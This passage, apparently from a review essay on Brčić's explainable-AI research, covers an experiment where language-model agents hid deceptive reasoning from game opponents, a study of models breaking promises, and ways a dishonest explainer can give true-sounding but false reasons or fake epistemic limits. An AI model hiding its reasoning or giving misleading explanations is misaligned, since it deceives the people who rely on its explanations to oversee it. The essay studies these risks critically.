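Brčić helped run an experiment in which a model did have such an incentive. In *Effect of Private Deliberation*, Poje, Brcic and colleagues (2024) had language models play repeated two-player games and exchange explanations after each move. A "public" agent shared all its reasoning. A "private" agent first considered both options and a possible deception in a passage that the software removed before the opponent saw the message.

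Each game had 15 iterations, and the researchers averaged the results over 10 runs. A lower score is better in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both betray, while a higher score is better in the other games.

| Game and opponent | Private agent | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, public agent (GPT-4) | 1.43 | 3.76 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, public agent (GPT-3.5) | 1.45 | 2.45 |
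| Prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat | 2.71 | 2.46 |
| Stag hunt, public agent | 9.32 | 4.40 |
| Chicken, public agent | 5.16 | 2.38 |
| Battle of the sexes, public agent | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Head-tail, public agent | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The private agent did much better than the public one in three of the five games. It lost narrowly to tit-for-tat, a fixed rule that copies the opponent's last move and ignores anything the opponent writes. Poje and colleagues' conclusion that the private agent also outperformed this rule contradicts their scores.

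The experiment shows that a language model can profit while its opponent sees only part of its reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model profited because of the secrecy. The researchers also told the private agent to outsmart its opponent and to think step by step, and they gave the public agent neither instruction. A fair test would give both agents the same instructions and hide only one agent's reasoning.

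It is also a weak test of Theorem 1, because the opponent could not veto a move and the researchers did not vary how well the private agent understood its opponent, the subject of part (b). Both kinds of agent were poor at recognising which kind they were playing against.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that newer models also break public promises for their own benefit in six single-round games. The researchers supplied the promises, so they did not test whether models could write deceptive ones.

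Poje and colleagues cite both the 2018 survey and the impossibility survey in their discussion of explainability and deception. They write that a lack of explainability matters most with agents that can deceive, and that "we must rely on AI explainability for safety" in such cases. But by the reasoning of Theorem 1, an agent's own explanation deserves the least trust in those cases. Tit-for-tat did well by responding only to its opponent's actions, without reading any explanations.

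## Later proposals for better explanations

Brčić's later papers also propose ways to make explanations more honest. The most detailed proposal, meant to make deception harder, is in Krajna and colleagues' position paper on reinforcement learning, which cites the impossibility survey. Brčić's publication list still describes the paper as a preprint.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It observes a state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state. It uses this experience to learn a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state.

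### Why reinforcement learning is harder to explain

Krajna and colleagues illustrate their ideas with the problem of finding the shortest path between two points. They describe their examples only in words, but simple numbers make the difficulties easier to see. Suppose a van must get from a depot to a clinic and can start by driving to North or South. The bridge between North and the clinic is closed one day in five, which forces the van to take a long detour. The driver learns whether the bridge is closed only on reaching North.

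| Route | Chance | First road | Rest of trip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, bridge open | 80% | 10 min | 20 min | 30 min |
| North, bridge closed | 20% | 10 min | 70 min | 80 min |
| South | 100% | 20 min | 25 min | 45 min |

Let the reward for each road be minus the minutes it takes. The value of taking action a in state s is then

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where E is the average over chance events, R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the next action. The factor γ discounts later rewards, and here it is 1. North has a value of −10 + 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × (−70) = −40, and South has a value of −45. An agent that minimises average travel time therefore drives to North.

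Krajna and colleagues name three reasons why such a choice is harder to explain than a loan decision. One is delayed reward. The value −40 combines the next ten minutes with everything that might happen afterwards, so an explanation that lists only what the agent can see at the depot would leave out the bridge. Another is credit assignment, which means working out which earlier action deserves the credit or blame for a result. This is easy with one choice of road but harder in a game of chess, where dozens of moves lead to a single result.

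The remaining reason is that an agent's actions determine what data it sees next, whereas supervised learning usually assumes that examples are independent and come from the same distribution. An agent that always drives to South never learns about the bridge, so its experience can't support an explanation of what would have happened there. Banks have a milder version of this problem, because they never find out whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

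### Reactive and proactive explanations

Krajna and colleagues keep the usual distinctions between local and global explanations and between readable models and post-hoc methods. They add four more: whether the explanation takes the future into account, whether the environment is deterministic or random, whether the policy is deterministic or random, and whether there is one agent or several.

They divide explanations mainly by how many time steps and actions bear on the decision. If a self-driving car stops, a reactive explanation is that a pedestrian appeared in front of it. A proactive explanation adds that the car would otherwise have hit the pedestrian. People usually infer the second part themselves, so reactive explanations work in familiar situations. They work less well for a move in chess or Go whose purpose becomes clear only much later.

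Their main table sorts 28 papers into 15 reactive and 13 proactive ones. In a reactive example, Youri Coppens and colleagues made a readable copy of an agent that plays Super Mario and used heatmaps to show which parts of the screen influenced its next move. The heatmaps don't show what the agent stood to gain by jumping. In a proactive example, Jasper van der Waa and colleagues simulated both the agent's policy and the alternative a user had asked about, then reported how the consequences differed. This is more informative only if the user asks a good question.

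The division is useful but not very clean. For instance, Krajna and colleagues call reward decomposition reactive. This method splits Q into separate totals for different kinds of reward, such as kills and assists in the video game Dota 2, but those totals include expected future rewards. Three of the 28 papers also don't explain a reinforcement learning agent. Two use reinforcement learning to explain other models, and one builds causal models and tests them on a synthetic task and brain scans.

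The field has grown since then but still has no agreed classification. Saulières's *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and draws on 12 earlier surveys, including Krajna and colleagues'. Saulières sorts methods by what they explain (a whole policy, a sequence of events or a single action) and how they explain it. This is simpler than using six distinctions, and probably more useful to someone looking for a method.

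Much of the work is on making the policy itself readable. Saulières lists 54 papers that train a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a readable copy to an opaque one, most often a decision tree. Counterfactual explanations, which identify what would have to change for the agent to act differently, are under-represented. This gap is serious if the explainer may be dishonest, because a verifier can test a counterfactual. The 2024 cutoff also excludes most research on reasoning models, which are language models trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems in writing.

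### Three requirements for truthful explanations

Krajna and colleagues propose that a truthful explanation should be proactive, account for attitudes to risk, and respect what they call epistemological constraints, meaning the limits of what the decision maker knew and could compute.

A proactive explanation for the van has to describe the possible consequences of each choice. Krajna and colleagues suggest simulating the journey many times and drawing a heatmap of the roads used, with a second heatmap for the alternative first move. Of 1,000 simulated trips to North, about 800 would cross the bridge and 200 would take the detour. The maps would show why the bridge matters even though it is far from the depot.

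Risk attitudes matter because an average can leave out what a person cares about. If the clinic accepts deliveries only within 60 minutes, going to North fails on one day in five and going to South never fails. If a missed delivery counts as w extra minutes, the expected total is 40 + 0.2w minutes for North and still 45 for South, so South is better whenever w is above 25. An explanation that gives only the averages of 40 and 45 minutes would not help someone carrying urgent medicine.

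The epistemological requirement concerns how the agent reached its decision. If the agent has tried North only five times, there is about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that it has never seen the bridge closed. In that case, it would believe that North always takes 30 minutes. An honest explanation has to include the fact that this belief rests on five trips.

An opponent makes explanation harder still. In another of their examples, an adversary can lengthen one road by a fixed amount. Suppose the bridge is always open, and the adversary adds 20 minutes to one of the two routes without knowing which the van will take. Always choosing North could take 50 minutes. If the van tosses a coin, its average is at most 47.5 minutes whatever the adversary does:

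- Adversary delays North: 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 45 = 47.5
- Adversary delays South: 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 65 = 47.5

The explanation then has to justify the coin toss rather than the route it selected. Krajna and colleagues note that this is awkward when people face a decision only once, since a lower average travel time is little comfort to a driver whose single trip takes 65 minutes.

The epistemological requirement is the weakest part of the proposal. All the examples assume an agent that can compute the best solution exactly, so limits on its computation never arise. Krajna and colleagues defend this as a simpler place to start and leave approximate methods to future work. But reinforcement learning normally relies on approximate methods, and a dishonest explainer has the most to hide when they are used.

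### Would the requirements stop a dishonest explainer?

Krajna and colleagues cite the impossibility survey for Theorem 1, the argument that a decision maker can give a plausible explanation for a harmful decision. They imagine a bank whose credit model uses illegally obtained information. If the bank gives a refused customer a plausible explanation, the customer may never realise they have grounds to go to court. Krajna and colleagues say they aim to make such deception harder, but they don't claim that the requirements would prevent it.

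A proactive explanation helps because it makes predictions that someone can check. Suppose an operator who profits from the North route says the bridge closes on only one day in 20. If a verifier watches 20 trips and sees four closures, the verifier has reason to doubt the claim, because if it were true, four or more closures would occur in only about 1.6% of such samples.

But an explanation can predict the consequences correctly and still give a false reason for the decision. Suppose the operator owns a petrol station on the South road and sends the van that way for the fuel sales. They can say that South avoids the risk of missing the deadline, and every number in the explanation will be true. Krajna and colleagues recognise a similar problem, in which an algorithm could base a decision on harmful long-term consequences while its explanation cites harmless short-term ones that lead to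 the same decision.

Requiring explanations to include risk attitudes may make it easier for the operator to justify either route. The operator can justify North by claiming to care about the average, or South by claiming that missing a delivery is worse than losing 25 minutes. A verifier would need the operator to state in advance how many lost minutes a missed delivery is equivalent to, and then see whether the van changes route when the deadline is removed. Krajna and colleagues recommend testing how decisions change with different risk attitudes, but they don't say that someone other than the explainer should run the test.

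Epistemological constraints give operators another excuse. After a harmful decision, an operator could say that the agent had never seen the bridge closed, and an agent that makes five trips has a 33% chance of never seeing it closed. Krajna and colleagues warn about such "faked epistemic limits". The verifier could check the excuse against a record of the agent's training, if the operator could not edit it.

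The requirements would make some lies easier to catch, but only if a verifier has independent access to the agent, its records and its environment. Catching those lies would depend mostly on that access, and the proposal contains little about who should have it.

### The 2022 update

Krajna, Kovac and colleagues (2022) followed up the 2018 survey with *Explainable Artificial Intelligence: An Updated Perspective*, presented at the same conference. According to its abstract, newer surveys of explanation in supervised learning had converged on the main ideas. The update therefore looks beyond supervised learning to reinforcement learning and graph neural networks. It gives a detailed overview of explanation for graph neural networks, which process data about connected things, such as the atoms in a molecule. A note on Brčić's website also mentions causality and large models among the emerging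 subjects.

The most important addition is a list of real-world applications in which XAI had a concrete impact. Krajna, Kovac and colleagues say that "the list is short" and ask researchers to show that explanations change decisions outside experiments on datasets. Such evidence is a more useful test of the field than the number of papers or citations. The shortness of the list is also a rather uncomfortable finding, since a survey four years earlier had presented explanation as a condition for trust.

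### The XAI 2.0 manifesto

Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2024) set out a broader agenda in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*. The manifesto has 19 authors from fields including computer science, philosophy, psychology and human-computer interaction. They identified open problems through discussion and a reading of the literature, and do not describe a vote or formal ranking. The October 2023 preprint had 27 problems. The published version adds a 28th, which is how to explain models that several computers train together without pooling their data.

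| Category | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New types of AI | 2 | Explaining generative models |
| Current methods | 4 | Making explanations robust to small changes in the input |
| Use of concepts | 3 | Clarifying how XAI relates to trustworthiness |
| Evaluation | 3 | Agreeing on standard measures |
| Human-centred explanations | 4 | Finding causes that people can act on |
| Multiple dimensions | 2 | Helping different disciplines work together |
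| Adjusting explanations | 3 | Serving applicants, regulators and developers |
| Negative effects | 4 | Making explanations falsifiable |
| Effects on society | 3 | Reducing companies' power over individuals |

The paper presents a joint position rather than Brčić's own. The contribution statement credits Luca Longo with the original draft and gives Brčić the same list of roles as the other 17 authors. Some passages resemble Brčić's earlier work, including one warning that "malignant gain" could be unbounded if people relied only on explanations for protection against a superintelligent AI. Longo and colleagues conclude that explanation should be one safety measure among several, alongside restraint in building such systems.

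The manifesto does not fully support the 2022 update's claim that the main ideas have converged, since it lists unclear terminology as an open problem. Both could be right if researchers agree on the ideas but not on the terms. The manifesto also cites a review of 127 papers on counterfactual methods, of which only 36 tested the explanations on people.

An explanation is falsifiable if some observation could show it to be wrong. Longo and colleagues argue that without clear criteria for this, nobody can build a reliable benchmark or hold developers responsible for a false explanation. An explanation could also shift the blame for a mistake to someone who had no part in it. The bank's claim that 4,000 euros less debt would have changed the result is falsifiable, because a regulator can submit the altered application. If the bank says only that it considered her "overall profile", the regulator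 has nothing to test.

Longo and colleagues suggest testing explanations as hypotheses, following the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientific theories must be open to refutation. They connect this to abuse by people, such as when an employer discriminates against job applicants and gives barely plausible reasons. The suggestion is sensible but incomplete because they don't specify what evidence would refute an explanation or how many tests it should pass. Mayne and colleagues' 2026 experiment advances this part of the agenda by scoring explanations on whether they helped predict a model's answers to similar questions.

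Generative models pose a different problem because they use billions of parameters to produce long outputs, such as text or images, while most XAI methods explain a category or a number. The models' neurons are also hard to interpret individually because one neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers think this happens because a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, which they call superposition.

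For example, a network could store three concepts in two neurons:

- Concept A: (1, 0)
- Concept B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Concept C: (−0.5, −0.87)

If the first neuron's value is −0.5, the network could be representing either B or C, and the second neuron's value is needed to tell which. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to convert such values into features like those in circuit tracing, ideally with one concept each.

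Longo and colleagues regard this and other kinds of mechanistic interpretability as promising, but say that the good results came from small models and toy problems. That description is out of date, because circuit tracing has since given partial explanations of a commercial language model. Longo and colleagues also suggest restricting how models train so that they are easier to understand. Gao and colleagues' sparse language models support that idea on a small scale, but the manifesto's question of whether such methods work at full scale is still open.
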